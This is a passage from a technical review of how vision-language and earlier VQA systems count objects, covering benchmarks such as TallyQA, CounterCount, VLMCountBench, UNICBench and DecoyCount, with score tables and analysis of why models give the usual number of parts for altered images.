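| StackNMN, built from modules | 47.56 | 46.10 | 52.83 |
| X-Att, transformer | 56.28 | 46.30 | 57.05 |
| X-BERT, transformer | 54.58 | 42.34 | 56.84 |
| Base transformer | 59.19 | 48.33 | 61.84 |
| Base transformer with extra training | 59.87 | 50.75 | 62.21 |

All the transformers (networks made of self-attention layers) did better on animals and electronics than the systems built from modules. Modular systems should have an advantage with object types missing from the training questions, since a counting module could in principle work on any object.

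The scores are fairly high for systems of that period. Zhang and colleagues' system with the counting module scored 57.03% on VQA v2's "how many" questions after training on all of them. By that rough comparison, the base transformer answered counting questions about animals about as well as a specialised system answered counting questions in general. The transformer had not been trained on the answers to any counting questions about those animals.

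Whitehead and colleagues didn't report scores for the same questions with the answers left in training, so it is unclear how much removing the answers lowered accuracy. They also gave no blind baseline for these questions, and some of the correct answers must be guesses.

The base transformer also made mistakes that look like failures to connect the question to the image. It answered "0" for a photograph of three zebras and for another with seven animals in plain view. Whitehead and colleagues chose these examples to show the benefit of their extra training, so the examples don't indicate how common such errors are.

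That training had two parts. In one, the researchers hid a word such as "zebra" in a question, and the network had to match it to the same word in a question about a very different scene. Some of the wrong options came from similar-looking scenes, so the network had to find the object rather than rely on the background. In the other, the network learned to give similar vectors to questions that need the same skill, whatever object they mention. Neither part needed answers, so the network could also learn from the held-out questions and their images.

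In a smaller comparison, average accuracy on held-out counting questions rose from 58.03% to 59.80% with only the first part, which learns to find the object, and to 58.83% with only the second, which learns what counting questions have in common. With both, it reached 60.71%. In a check on 320 examples, the network placed the correct region among its five best matches for a word 59.12% of the time, up from 43.71%.

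Some evidence suggests that counting practice also transfers in current models. *Counting Circuits* trained three of them on synthetic images of dots and polygons and found that they became more accurate on the PixMo-Count photographs too. However, the photographed objects may well have been familiar to the models, so this result doesn't show whether they can count unfamiliar types.

### Specialised counters and vision-language models

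Researchers now use the term "open-set counting" for counting whatever objects the user names, with no fixed list of types. Hou, Mi and colleagues (2025) compared two approaches to this task in *Assessing the Visual Enumeration Abilities of Specialized Counting Architectures and Vision-Language Models*. They tested three specialised counters (PseCo, TFOC and T2ICount), which take the name of a category and count matching objects, and four vision-language models, all of which now have newer versions.

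They used three sets of images, with no more than 40 objects per image. FSC-147 contains photographs of many kinds of object. FSCD-LVIS has more rare categories. SolidCount, which Hou and colleagues made with 3D graphics software, shows 8 to 40 simple solids per image, in eight shapes and eight colours, with almost no overlap. The table gives the share of exact answers and, after the slash, the mean absolute error (the average distance between the answer and the true count). For the vision-language models, it gives the best result from up to three prompts.

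| System | FSC-147 | SolidCount | FSCD-LVIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51% / 2.43 | 80% / 0.41 | 4% / 14.66 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 21% / 3.39 | 61% / 0.64 | 1% / 13.72 |
| GPT-5 | 20% / 3.46 | 21% / 2.07 | 1% / 15.86 |
| Qwen3-VL | 23% / 3.66 | 30% / 1.67 | 0% / 18.42 |
| T2ICount | 38% / 3.66 | 3% / 67.53 | 2% / 24.05 |
| TFOC | 14% / 7.78 | 3% / 192.05 | 1% / 19.53 |
| PseCo | 1% / 31.77 | 6% / 253.85 | 0.3% / 108.46 |

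On FSC-147, T2ICount gave more exact answers than any vision-language model except Gemini. On SolidCount, where the images are much simpler, the specialised counters were off by dozens or hundreds of objects.

Much of that error came from the background. Half of the SolidCount design uses plain grey fabric and half uses a checkerboard, and the counters often counted the squares. PseCo's average error was 101 on grey and 406 on the checkerboard, while Gemini's, averaged over the prompts, was 0.71 and 0.76. The counters' instructions may have added to the error, since they named the category only as "geometric shapes".

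PseCo's failure was also partly due to its detection threshold. When Hou and colleagues chose the threshold using separate SolidCount images, the average error fell from 253.85 to 6.28, though only 9% of the answers were exact. Choosing the threshold this way requires labelled examples of the new kind of image, which a user who wants to count something new may not have.

The wording of the prompt sometimes made a large difference to how well the vision-language models counted. One prompt asked only for the number, another also asked for a label for each object, and a third asked for a box and a label for each. On SolidCount, the third prompt produced a large improvement for Claude and a medium one for Gemini, but none for GPT-5. On FSC-147, it improved only Gemini's results, and only slightly. Qwen3-VL couldn't follow the longer instructions.

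SolidCount also helps to explain what makes mixed scenes hard. Averaged over the prompts, Gemini was right on 52.7% of images in which all the solids had the same shape and on 70.4% of those with varied shapes. Varied colours also helped. Hou and colleagues suggested that a model is more likely to skip an object or count it twice when all the objects look alike. Every solid in these images belonged in the count, whereas the difficulty Ren and colleagues described arises when a system has to count some objects and leave out others.

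Every system did badly on FSCD-LVIS, but the low scores can't be attributed to its rare categories, because Hou and colleagues found that many of its labels were questionable. Some objects were cut off at the edge of the photograph or barely visible against the background, and some categories, such as "log", had no clear boundary between one object and the next. They concluded that the set may not be suitable for measuring counting ability, though its rare categories would seem to make it the best of the three for studying unfamiliar objects.

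### When is an object unseen?

"Unseen" had a different meaning in each of the experiments on VQA.

| Experiment | Do training questions mention the object? | Do they ask how many there are? | Do training images show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramakrishnan and colleagues | No | No | Often |
| Farazi and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Agrawal, Kembhavi and colleagues | Yes | Yes, with other answers | Yes |
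| Whitehead and colleagues | Yes | Not with an answer | Yes |

The researchers could fill in such a table because they had every training question and photograph, though the image networks had also been trained on other collections of labelled objects. Outsiders can't fill in any of the columns for Gemini, Claude and GPT-5, because the companies haven't disclosed the training data. Hou and colleagues called their models' performance on FSC-147 "zero-shot", meaning that the models received no examples from it as part of the test. They didn't establish which of its categories or photographs were in the models' training data.

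Rare objects are a poor substitute for missing ones when the training set is this large, because it may still contain many pictures of them. If an object appears in one image in a million, a collection of 400 million images contains about 400 pictures of it. VQA has about 200,000 photographs, so it would most likely contain none.

Open training data would only partly help. A program can search captions for a word, as Testolin and colleagues did for numbers, but it will miss an alpaca in the background of a photograph captioned "our farm holiday". To rule out such images, someone would have to run a detector for the object over the whole collection, and the detector would also make mistakes.

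Making new images avoids the risk that a model has memorised the answers, but the images may still show familiar objects. Hou and colleagues generated new images for SolidCount, but any large model's training data includes cubes and spheres. Altered versions of familiar objects, such as an animal with an extra leg, are also rare in training data, but they mainly test whether a model relies on the usual number.

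A more convincing test could use invented shapes. Researchers would show the model one example, give it a made-up name, and ask how many there are in a new image. They would also need matching images of familiar objects, with the same sizes and positions, so that any difference in accuracy was due only to the unfamiliar shape. Finally, they would have to check that the model can pick out a single example of the shape among others, because otherwise a failure to recognise the object would look like a failure to count it. The early systems' scores on novel nouns could not distinguish between these two failures.

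## Do models count the parts of a familiar object or recall the usual number?

A model that has learned that dogs have four legs can answer "How many legs does this dog have?" correctly without counting, so a correct answer about a familiar object may not show that the model can count. Unlike the language priors in VQA, which linked answers to the wording of questions, this shortcut links a number to the object in the picture.

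To find out whether a model counts or recalls, researchers change the number of parts in a picture of a familiar object and ask how many there are. They call the altered picture a counterfactual image. A model that recalls will still give the usual number instead of the new one.

### A dog with an extra leg

Suppose a picture shows a dog with five legs and a model answers "4". The model may have recalled the usual number, counted the legs but missed one, or misread the question as being about dogs in general. Using several pictures and a clearer instruction can separate these explanations. The table shows the answers to expect under each one.

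| What the model does | Ordinary dog | Five legs | Three legs | Five legs, told to count only what is visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts correctly | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Recalls the usual number | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Misses one leg | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Misreads the question | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The three-legged dog is especially useful because overlooking legs can't explain an answer of four. An answer such as 6 or 7 for the five-legged dog suggests ordinary miscounting. A model may do all of these things at different times, so the important measure is how often each answer occurs.

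### Five models on altered images

For *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 464 pictures, each in three sizes. For the animal pictures, OpenAI's o4-mini listed 100 well-known species. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash then made a side view of each and added a leg in the middle of the body. The researchers inspected the results and kept 91 animals that clearly had exactly one extra leg: 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. They made altered logos with GPT-4o, placed the car badges on pictures of cars by hand, and used programs to draw flags, game boards and grids.

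The five models tested were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. On 66 unaltered pictures, all five identified every subject and gave every usual count correctly. The next table shows their average results on the altered pictures, as percentages of all answers.

| Counting task | Example of a change | Correct (%) | Usual number (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal legs | 4 to 5 | 2.12 | 94.14 |
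| Parts of logos | Adidas stripes, 3 to 4 | 6.13 | 92.99 |
| Stars and stripes on flags | US stripes, 13 to 14 | 9.25 | 88.92 |
| Chess pieces | 32 to 31 | 26.25 | 67.92 |
| Rows and columns of boards | Sudoku rows, 9 to 10 | 2.26 | 93.45 |
| Marks in a patterned grid | One cell breaks the pattern | 22.44 | 43.45 |

Across these six tasks, the models were right 11.4% of the time, and about 90% of their wrong answers were the usual number. The paper's headline accuracy is higher (17.05%) because it includes a seventh task, which asks yes/no questions about optical illusions. The models scored about 50% on that task, no better than chance.

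The researchers invented the grids, so the models couldn't have memorised the right number for a cell. In this task, the "usual number" is the one a viewer would expect from the surrounding cells. It accounted for 56% of the wrong answers, which suggests that a pattern within the picture can also lead a model to the wrong count.

The extra legs were fairly easy to see. People chose the right number 93.75% of the time after seeing an altered animal for two seconds, and 50% of the time after a fifth of a second. They chose from a list of options, while the models had to produce a number. Moondream-2B, a small model with a counting mode that marks the position of each object it finds, scored 74.36% on the same animals.

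However, these animals only gained legs, so the answer "4" for a five-legged dog could still mean that the model missed one. The perfect scores on ordinary animals suggest that models don't generally miss legs, but an unexpected leg in the middle of the body may be easier to miss than the others.

Vo and colleagues also asked yes/no questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?". Accuracy fell from 100% on the original pictures to 25.11% on the altered ones. This is weaker evidence because the right answer was always "yes" for the originals and "no" for the altered pictures, so a model that always said "yes" would fall even further, from 100% to 0%.

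### Separating recall from poor counting

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) was designed to separate the two kinds of error. It has 554 pairs of pictures. One picture in each pair shows a subject with the usual number of some part, and the other shows the same subject with more or fewer. Most of the counts are small, so that counting should be easy. The researchers generated all the pictures with Google's Nano-Banana image model and checked them by hand.

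Each question offered four options: the number shown, the usual number and two others. For altered pictures, the researchers recorded whether a model chose the number shown, the usual number or one of the other two.

They tested 14 open-weight models from the Qwen and Gemma families, along with GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, all with reasoning turned off. Average accuracy was 91.6% on ordinary pictures and 49.5% on altered ones. On the altered pictures, the models chose the usual number 39.1% of the time and another wrong number 11.4% of the time, so the usual number made up 77% of the errors. If the models had chosen at random among the wrong options, it would have made up a third. The models gave the usual number about as often when they had to answer without a list of options, so the list wasn't the cause.

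When the right answer is only one away from the usual number, a model that miscounts by one can seem to be recalling the usual number. Pictures with parts removed help to rule this out, because overlooking a leg can't turn three legs into four. The models gave the usual number for 64–67% of these pictures, but for 22–36% of those with parts added, where overlooking a part could produce the usual number.

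Some of the failure was still due to poor counting. On altered pictures, accuracy fell from 69% when two parts were visible to 20% when seven or more were. Accuracy did not fall in this way on ordinary pictures, where a model can answer correctly by recalling the usual number, however many parts there are. High accuracy on ordinary pictures is therefore poor evidence that a model counts.

The size of the counts may also help explain why the two studies got different results on flags. The models in CounterCount scored 78% on altered flags, such as a Japanese flag with two red circles, while the models Vo and colleagues tested scored 9.25% on flags that could have 14 stripes. The studies also used different models and question formats.

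Accuracy also depended on the subject. For bugs and other crawling creatures, the models were right on 20% of altered pictures and gave the usual number on 73%. For buildings, they were right on 82% and gave the usual number on only 9%. Perhaps this is because a cottage with three chimneys is less unusual than a spider with four legs.

People scored 98.9% on the ordinary pictures and 97.5% on the altered ones, but the comparison with models slightly favours people. Each human answer was the majority vote of 25 people, all of whom had passed a qualifying trial in which six of the ten pictures were altered, so they knew to expect unusual numbers.

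### Can instructions or examples make a model count?

Clearer instructions fixed few of the errors, which suggests that misreading the question did not cause most of them. Vo and colleagues told the five models they tested to ignore prior knowledge and answer only from the picture, which raised average accuracy across all seven tasks from 17.05% to 18.92%. Asking the models to double-check their answers raised it to 19.75%. On the animal task, telling the models to locate each leg before counting raised accuracy from 2.12% to 2.80%.

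Alzahrani and colleagues tried a similar warning and several other ways of getting models to rely on the picture. The table shows the average change on altered pictures, in percentage points.

| Change | Models | Accuracy | Usual-number answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn that counts may be unrealistic and ask for only what is visible | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Blur everything except the parts to be counted | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
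| Turn on reasoning | 4 | +3.8 | −3.2 |
| Increase attention to the parts to be counted | 14 | +3.3 | −4.0 |

The last change multiplies the attention weights on the relevant region by two or three in selected heads, then rescales the weights to sum to one. Tripling the weight of a region that had 10% of a head's attention would raise its share to 25%. Some versions also removed attention to the rest of the picture. The method needs hand-drawn boxes around the parts, and the researchers reported the best of 12 settings for each model, so the gain is closer to an upper limit than to what a user could expect.

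Replacing a name such as "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the picture alone was enough to trigger the usual number.

Larger changes to the input had larger effects. Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds from their pictures, which for the animals meant cropping to the legs. Average accuracy rose to 38.14%, and the share of answers giving the usual number fell from 75.70% to 35.12%. But other wrong answers rose from about 7% to 27%, which means many of the usual-number answers became ordinary miscounts.

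A test with o4-mini shows the same thing more clearly. The researchers gave it one ordinary and one altered animal as labelled examples, then told it that the animal in the question had an unusual number of legs. The share of its answers that gave the usual number fell from 97.25% to 13.04%, but its accuracy rose only from 0.18% to 8.30%. An error that matches the usual number therefore doesn't prove that the model could have counted correctly.

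GPT-4.1 improved from 9.52% to 60.81% with the same help. Some of that gain may come from guessing, since once "4" is ruled out for a dog, "5" has a good chance of being right.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, gave models more examples and no hint about the animal being asked about. Each prompt included up to 32 pictures of ordinary and altered animals, labelled with the correct leg counts, and the answers were balanced where possible. With 16 examples, accuracy on altered animals rose by 32.6 points for the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL and 29.4 points for the 235-billion-parameter version. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions gained 11 and 8.6 points.

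Accuracy on ordinary animals fell by 7.0 points in the 32-billion-parameter model and 6.3 in the largest. If the examples had only taught the models to vary their guesses, accuracy would probably have fallen much further. The two larger models could apparently count many of the legs they had previously got wrong.

Vo and colleagues found more direct evidence that a model can have the information it needs and still answer wrongly. They trained a probe, a small classifier, on the internal activations of the visual encoder in a small version of LLaVA-OneVision. The probe distinguished four-legged from five-legged mammals with 95.26% accuracy, but the full model answered "4" for 99.43% of the five-legged ones. The full model also scored only 65.52% at distinguishing four plain rectangles from five, so recalling the usual number was not its only weakness.

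### Results for newer models

Vo and colleagues later also tested GPT-5, which averaged 30.72% over the seven tasks, and Grok 4, which averaged 17.71%. GPT-5 was right on 84.72% of the altered chessboards but only 4.76% of the altered animals.

Bytedance Seed's *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026) reports scores on the same benchmark for several other models, alongside scores on CountBench, where the pictures don't conflict with a usual number.

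| Model | CountBench | Vo and colleagues' benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 High | 91.0 | 21.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.0 | 24.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.0 | 30.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 50.6 |
| Seed1.8 | 96.3 | 62.0 |

Three models with identical CountBench scores got at most 30.2 on the altered pictures. The two strongest did much better, and Bytedance Seed's *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) reports 77.4 for Seed2.0 Pro, so the weakness is not a fixed limit of such models. The card doesn't separate the tasks, so the improvement might come from the chessboard or illusion tasks rather than from counting legs. Test conditions also differ between sources, since Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 16.02 in the original study. Newer models may also have trained on similar pictures, because the benchmark is public.

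On CounterCount, Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy of the 16 models on ordinary pictures, at 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on altered ones. The open model Gemma-4-31B scored 64.6% on the altered pictures, ahead of both closed models, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. The closed models might do better with reasoning turned on, but the researchers tested that only on four open models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released newer models that none of these tests covers.

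### Is the usual number a reasonable answer?

One objection is that these pictures are unnatural and the usual number is nearly always right. Suppose one dog picture in 10,000 shows five legs, and a model finds evidence in one picture that is 100 times as likely if the dog has five legs as if it has four. The odds still favour four by about 100 to 1, so "4" is the sensible answer. A fifth leg in a generated picture may also be a mistake that the user doesn't want counted.

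But if the visual evidence favoured five legs by a million to one, the final odds would be 100 to 1 in favour of five. People could see the extra legs clearly within two seconds, and the probe suggests that the evidence can be strong inside a model too. The question is also about the animal in the picture.

Some of the altered pictures aren't strange, since chessboards with 31 pieces are common and some real dogs have three legs. The fact that the pictures are artificial can't alone explain the errors either, because the models scored 91.6% on CounterCount's ordinary pictures, which came from the same image generator as the altered ones.

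Relying less on the usual number does have a cost, as the results of Wang and colleagues show. For the 32-billion-parameter model, 16 examples added 32.6 points on altered animals and took away 7.0 on ordinary ones. If a share *p* of the pictures is altered, the examples improve overall accuracy only when

$$32.6\,p > 7.0\,(1 - p)$$

which means that *p* must be above about 18%. Someone with ordinary animal photographs would get better answers without the examples. An inspector looking for missing parts might accept more errors on normal items in return for catching the abnormal ones, even if those were much rarer than 18%.

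## Which number questions need language and vision together?

The third claim by Sorodoc and colleagues, that number questions need a good combined understanding of language and vision, goes back to the results on VQA. Agrawal and colleagues made a narrower comment on those results. They listed "how many" among the question types that need more reasoning, and noted that a description of the whole scene gave their systems no extra help with such questions.

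Nearly every question about an image needs language and vision together. To answer what colour the cup is, a system has to read "cup", find the cup in the image and identify its colour. Saying that number questions need both is therefore informative only if they need the combination more than other questions do, or if systems fail mainly on the number questions that need it most.

### Five steps in one question

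Chattopadhyay and colleagues used the question "How many bottles are there in the fridge?" to show what a system has to work out from the wording. In full, the task has five steps:

1. Find the noun. The question is about bottles, not fridges.
2. Apply the condition. Only bottles in the fridge count.
3. Pick out the objects. The system has to locate each bottle, including any that are partly hidden.
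4. Exclude the others, such as jars on the same shelf.
5. Add up, counting each bottle once.

Suppose a photograph shows an open fridge with six bottles and four jars in it, and three more bottles on the counter beside it. If the question is how many bottles are in the fridge, the right answer is 6. Counting the jars as well would give 10, and counting the bottles on the counter as well would give 9.

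| Step that fails | What the system does | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Find the noun | Counts fridges | 1 |
| Apply the condition | Counts every bottle in the photograph | 9 |
| Pick out the objects | Misses a bottle behind another one | 5 |
| Exclude the others | Counts the jars too | 10 |
| Add up | Counts one bottle twice | 7 |

Finding the noun takes only language, locating bottles is mostly a visual task, and adding up needs neither. Applying the condition and excluding the jars need both language and vision, because the system has to compare the words with the image.

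In most photographs, it is harder to tell from the answer which mistake the system made. If the fridge held one jar instead of four, counting the jar and counting a bottle twice would both give 7. Mistakes can also cancel out. A system that ignores the condition but overlooks three bottles answers 6 and gets full marks.

A yes/no question about the same photograph, such as "Is there a bottle in the fridge?", has the same noun and the same condition, but a system can overlook five of the six bottles and still answer it correctly. To answer the number question, it has to classify every bottle and jar correctly. Number questions combine language and vision in the same way as other questions, but leave less room for error.

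### What people can answer without the picture

Agrawal and colleagues measured how much people depend on seeing the photograph. Some people received only the question, some also received a caption written by another person, and some saw the photograph.

| Type of question | Question only (%) | With a caption (%) | With the image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 25.77 | 39.68 | 83.39 |
| Yes/no | 67.60 | 78.97 | 95.77 |
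| Other | 21.22 | 44.41 | 72.67 |

A caption added 14 points on number questions and 23 on questions that were neither yes/no nor number. Seeing the photograph instead of the caption added another 44 points on number questions and 28 on the others. A caption may mention a fridge full of drinks, but it rarely gives the number of bottles. The caption scores come from 3,000 training questions and the rest from the test set, so small differences would mean little, but these are large.

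People therefore need to see the picture more for number questions than for other kinds, which supports the part of the claim about vision. The scores don't measure whether the wording was hard to understand. A system given only the image scored 0.42% on number questions, but its input didn't indicate that the question asked for a number.

The early systems' scores don't reveal which step failed either. An accuracy of 36.77% could come from misreading the question, missing objects or adding them up wrongly. Chattopadhyay and colleagues removed one possible cause from their Count-QA test by keeping only questions whose condition made no difference to the count. To find out whether conditions cause errors, researchers needed questions whose condition changes the count.

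### Simple and complex questions in TallyQA

Acharya and colleagues built TallyQA to distinguish simple counting questions from complex ones. They called a question simple if a system could answer it by detecting objects, as in "How many dogs are there?", and complex if it needed more, as in "How many dogs are eating?". The dataset has 287,907 questions, of which 76,477 are complex.

About 800 crowd workers wrote 19,500 of the complex questions. They could not submit questions of the form "How many x?", and the condition they added had to affect the answer. A worker could ask how many men were wearing glasses only if at least one man was wearing them and at least one was not. For questions with the answer zero, workers asked about something missing from the photograph, such as spotted dogs when the only dog had no spots.

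The other questions came mainly from VQA v2 and Visual Genome, another collection of annotated photographs. Acharya and colleagues sorted these with a program that removed phrases such as "in the photo" and then classified a question as simple if it had one noun, no adjectives and no adverbs. The fridge question has two nouns, so it would be complex. As described, the rule would wrongly classify "How many dogs are eating?", the paper's own example of a complex question, as simple. The complex test set avoids this problem because it contains only questions that crowd workers wrote and the researchers checked by hand.

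By this rule, 78,455 of the 113,254 counting questions in VQA v2, or 69%, are simple. For most of them, a system needs language only to find the noun. Difficulty combining language and vision is therefore unlikely to be the main reason systems did badly on VQA's number questions.

The table shows accuracy on the two test sets. RCN is Acharya and colleagues' own network, which compares pairs of boxes, and the counting module is the component that removes duplicate boxes.

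| System | Simple (%) | Complex (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer 1 | 53.5 | 43.9 |
| Question only | 44.6 | 39.1 |
| Image only | 46.1 | 26.4 |
| Question and image, basic network | 54.7 | 48.8 |
| Detector, first noun only | 50.6 | 15.0 |
| MUTAN | 56.5 | 49.1 |
| Counting module | 70.5 | 50.9 |
| RCN | 71.8 | 56.2 |

The detector ignores the condition because, like Chattopadhyay and colleagues' program, it uses only the first noun in the question. Its score was within three points of the score for always answering 1 on simple questions, but 29 points below it on complex ones. Because of the rule about glasses, even a system that counted perfectly would get almost every complex question wrong if it ignored the condition. Some of the 15% that the detector got right probably came from mistakes that happened to cancel out.

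Individual answers fit this explanation. For one photograph, the question was how many chairs had a girl sitting on them, and the correct answer was 1. The detector answered 7, the counting module 2 and RCN 1. For another, the question was how many players wore red uniforms, and the correct answer was 3. The detector answered 11, the counting module 4 and RCN 3.

The counting module counted boxes well, but this helped little on complex questions. It beat the constant guess by 17 points on simple questions and by 7 on complex ones. RCN's lead over the constant guess fell less, from 18.3 points to 12.3. On complex questions with position words such as "left" or "near", RCN was 6.38 points more accurate than the counting module.

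RCN also compares each object with patches of the background, which a detector ignores. A question about dogs lying in the grass, for example, requires the system to find the grass. When Acharya and colleagues removed this comparison, accuracy fell by 2.4 points on simple questions and 4.4 on complex ones. The larger loss suggests that complex questions were hard partly because the system had to connect objects to the rest of the scene.

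The gap between the two test sets has other possible causes. The training set had three times as many simple questions as complex ones, and only 3,902 of its 249,318 questions came from the crowd workers who wrote all the complex test questions. Acharya and colleagues suspected that complex questions need more training data because they involve so many different attributes.

### Later tests with conditions

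These 2018 scores are now mainly of historical interest, and later papers don't always report the two test sets separately. *VL-JEPA* (2025), for example, follows a 2022 paper in giving one weighted average. If each set is weighted by its number of questions, RCN's 71.8% and 56.2% would average 65.5%. A system that did equally well on both kinds of question could have the same average, so the average doesn't show the difference between them, which TallyQA was built to measure.

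Newer benchmarks still use conditions that change the answer. *From Where Things Are to What They Are For* (2026) instructs question writers to make every condition reduce the count, as in "How many of the wine bottles are still sealed?". The answer must also be at least 2, so the best constant guess for TallyQA would always be wrong here. The hardest questions add another operation, such as finding the largest number of wine bottles from the same brand. *HoloCount* (2026) separates conditions on what to count, such as colour, from conditions on where to count. A system that fails only on the second kind probably has trouble with location rather than with conditions in general.

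### Shapes instead of photographs

When a model answers a question about a photograph incorrectly, it is hard to tell whether the wording or the image caused the error. CLEVR, a synthetic dataset from 2017, reduces the visual difficulty by using simple geometric shapes on a plain background. Its questions cover counting, comparing numbers, naming attributes and checking whether an object exists. Sorodoc and colleagues report that systems of the time did badly when they had to store one result while computing another, for example to decide whether two counts were equal.

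RCN's predecessor did well on CLEVR, but on photographs it counted about as badly as a blind system. Acharya and colleagues blamed its coarse grid, which worked for CLEVR's shapes but not for photographs, which need higher resolution. So in this case the network could handle questions with several parts but couldn't detect the objects well enough.

VLMCountBench, the benchmark in *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20*, uses even simpler images. A program draws triangles, squares and circles with black outlines on a white background, all the same size and placed at random without overlapping. Each image contains one, two or three kinds of shape, with 1 to 20 of each kind, and the model has to give a separate count for each. There are 200 questions for images with one kind of shape, 200 for two kinds and 200 for three.

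The table shows the share of counts that were exactly right.

| Model | One shape (%) | Two shapes (%) | Three shapes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 26 | 21 | 22 |
| Kimi VL A3B | 29 | 22 | 19 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 38 | 33 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 39 | 23 |
| Ernie 4.5 | 52 | 43 | 38 |
| GLM 4.5V | 56 | 49 | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58 | 54 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 60 | 56 | 45 |

The paper concludes that models count reliably when only one kind of shape is present and fail when kinds are mixed. The results support the second claim better than the first. Average accuracy fell from 45% with one kind of shape to 40% with two and 31% with three, but the 26–60% accuracy on identical shapes is too low to call reliable. Many wrong answers were close, since the best models were off by only about 4% of the true count on average.

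The scoring credits each shape separately, which makes the results for mixed images look better than they are. If Qwen2.5's errors on the three shapes were independent, its 45% score would mean it got all three counts right in about 9% of images.

The drop resembles the trouble with mixed scenes that Ren and colleagues described in 2015, but the tasks differ. In VLMCountBench, every shape belongs in one of the counts, so the model doesn't have to leave anything out. The range of each count is the same at all three levels, so larger counts can't explain the drop. But images with three kinds contain about three times as many shapes in the same space, and the model must track three totals in one reply. Crowding or the longer answer could account for some of the errors.

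Asking about only one kind of shape in a mixed image would test more directly whether a model can exclude the other shapes from its count. Jia and colleagues did this with red and blue discs, and Alghisi and colleagues did it with distractors that differed from the counted objects in class or attributes. In both tests, the extra objects affected accuracy.

Giving the shapes in VLMCountBench random colours made GPT-4o and GLM 4.5V more accurate, perhaps because neighbouring shapes were easier to tell apart, but it made Ernie 4.5 and Qwen2.5 much less accurate. Randomising their sizes generally had less effect.

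Breaking the task into steps didn't help either. One prompt told the models to count the shapes in the left half of the image, then the right half, and add the results. Another told them to finish counting one kind of shape before starting the next. With the second prompt, models scored 15–35%, and their average error was 38–50% of the true count, larger than at any level with the original prompt. The paper compares both prompts with the scores for one shape. This exaggerates the harm, because a prompt about several kinds of shape makes sense only for mixed images. Most of the models also answered without writing out their reasoning, which may have left them unable to carry out the steps.

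### Three levels of question in UNICBench

VLMCountBench varies the image and leaves the question almost unchanged. In *UNICBench* (2026), Rong, Han and colleagues sorted questions by what the wording demands. The benchmark also covers text and audio, but its image part has 5,508 questions about 5,300 images at three levels:

- Pattern questions ask for a direct count, such as how many people are visible.
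- Semantic questions add an attribute, such as how many people are wearing red shirts.
- Reasoning questions add a rule. One asks how many folders in a screenshot have a modification date in 2022.

Rong and colleagues tested 21 models on the images and told them to reply with only a number. Exact accuracy ranged from 8.9% to 21.9%. The scores are low partly because the counts are large, averaging 64 and reaching 10,294. The table gives exact accuracy for five of the models and their mean absolute error at each level.

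| Model | Exact, all levels (%) | Error, pattern | Error, semantic | Error, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-241B | 21.9 | 61.1 | 74.9 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.3 | 71.1 | 291.1 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 17.2 | 25.4 | 78.9 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5 | 16.8 | 55.1 | 67.4 | 5.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.9 | 68.8 | 191.6 | 4.4 |

The abstract of *UNICBench* reports significant gaps on reasoning questions, and its supplement describes a steady decline in performance from pattern to semantic to reasoning questions. The average errors on images don't follow that order. All 21 models had their smallest errors on reasoning questions, and 19 had larger errors on semantic questions than on pattern questions.

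Rong and colleagues attribute the small errors on reasoning questions to the small true counts in many of them. GPT-5's average error rose sharply with the true count, from 2.5 for counts of 10 or less to 11.0 for counts between 11 and 100 and 312.4 for higher counts. Its average error of 5.9 on reasoning questions could therefore be good or bad, depending on how many objects those images contained. A few images of dense crowds could likewise have produced the larger errors on semantic questions.

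The main paper and its supplement give different shares of image questions for each level. The main paper puts 85.4% at the pattern level, 10.0% at the semantic level and 4.6% at the reasoning level, while the supplement gives 99.1%, 0.5% and 0.4%. The results fit the main paper's figures. Weighting Claude Sonnet 4's error at each level by those shares gives 78.1, exactly its published overall error, while the supplement's shares give 69.2. By the main paper's figures, about 250 image questions are at the reasoning level.

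A fair comparison would match the levels by true count, so that only the attribute or rule differed. The models in this test also had little chance to work through a rule, because several of them, including GPT-5, ran with reasoning turned down.

### Telling the model what to count

The most direct way to test whether a model fails to interpret a question is to state the counting rule and see whether the answer improves. *DecoyCount* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,586 images, each containing a "decoy", something that suggests a particular wrong number. One image shows six bottles in packaging printed with "24". Others contain reflections, lookalike objects or a group with more or fewer objects than people would expect.

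Each question came in two versions. The neutral version asked only for the count, and the other added a rule, such as "Do not count mirrored objects", that did not reveal the answer. The image and the correct answer stayed the same, so any change in accuracy came from the added rule.

| Model | Correct, neutral (%) | Correct, with rule (%) | Decoy, neutral (%) | Decoy, with rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
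| GPT-6 Astra | 43.1 | 65.2 | 40.2 | 17.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.3 | 44.4 | 37.3 | 21.5 |
| Qwen3.8-max | 28.2 | 49.9 | 50.7 | 25.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.2 | 38.7 | 40.0 | 23.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 25.1 | 38.0 | 45.0 | 27.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.1 | 32.9 | 55.2 | 36.7 |

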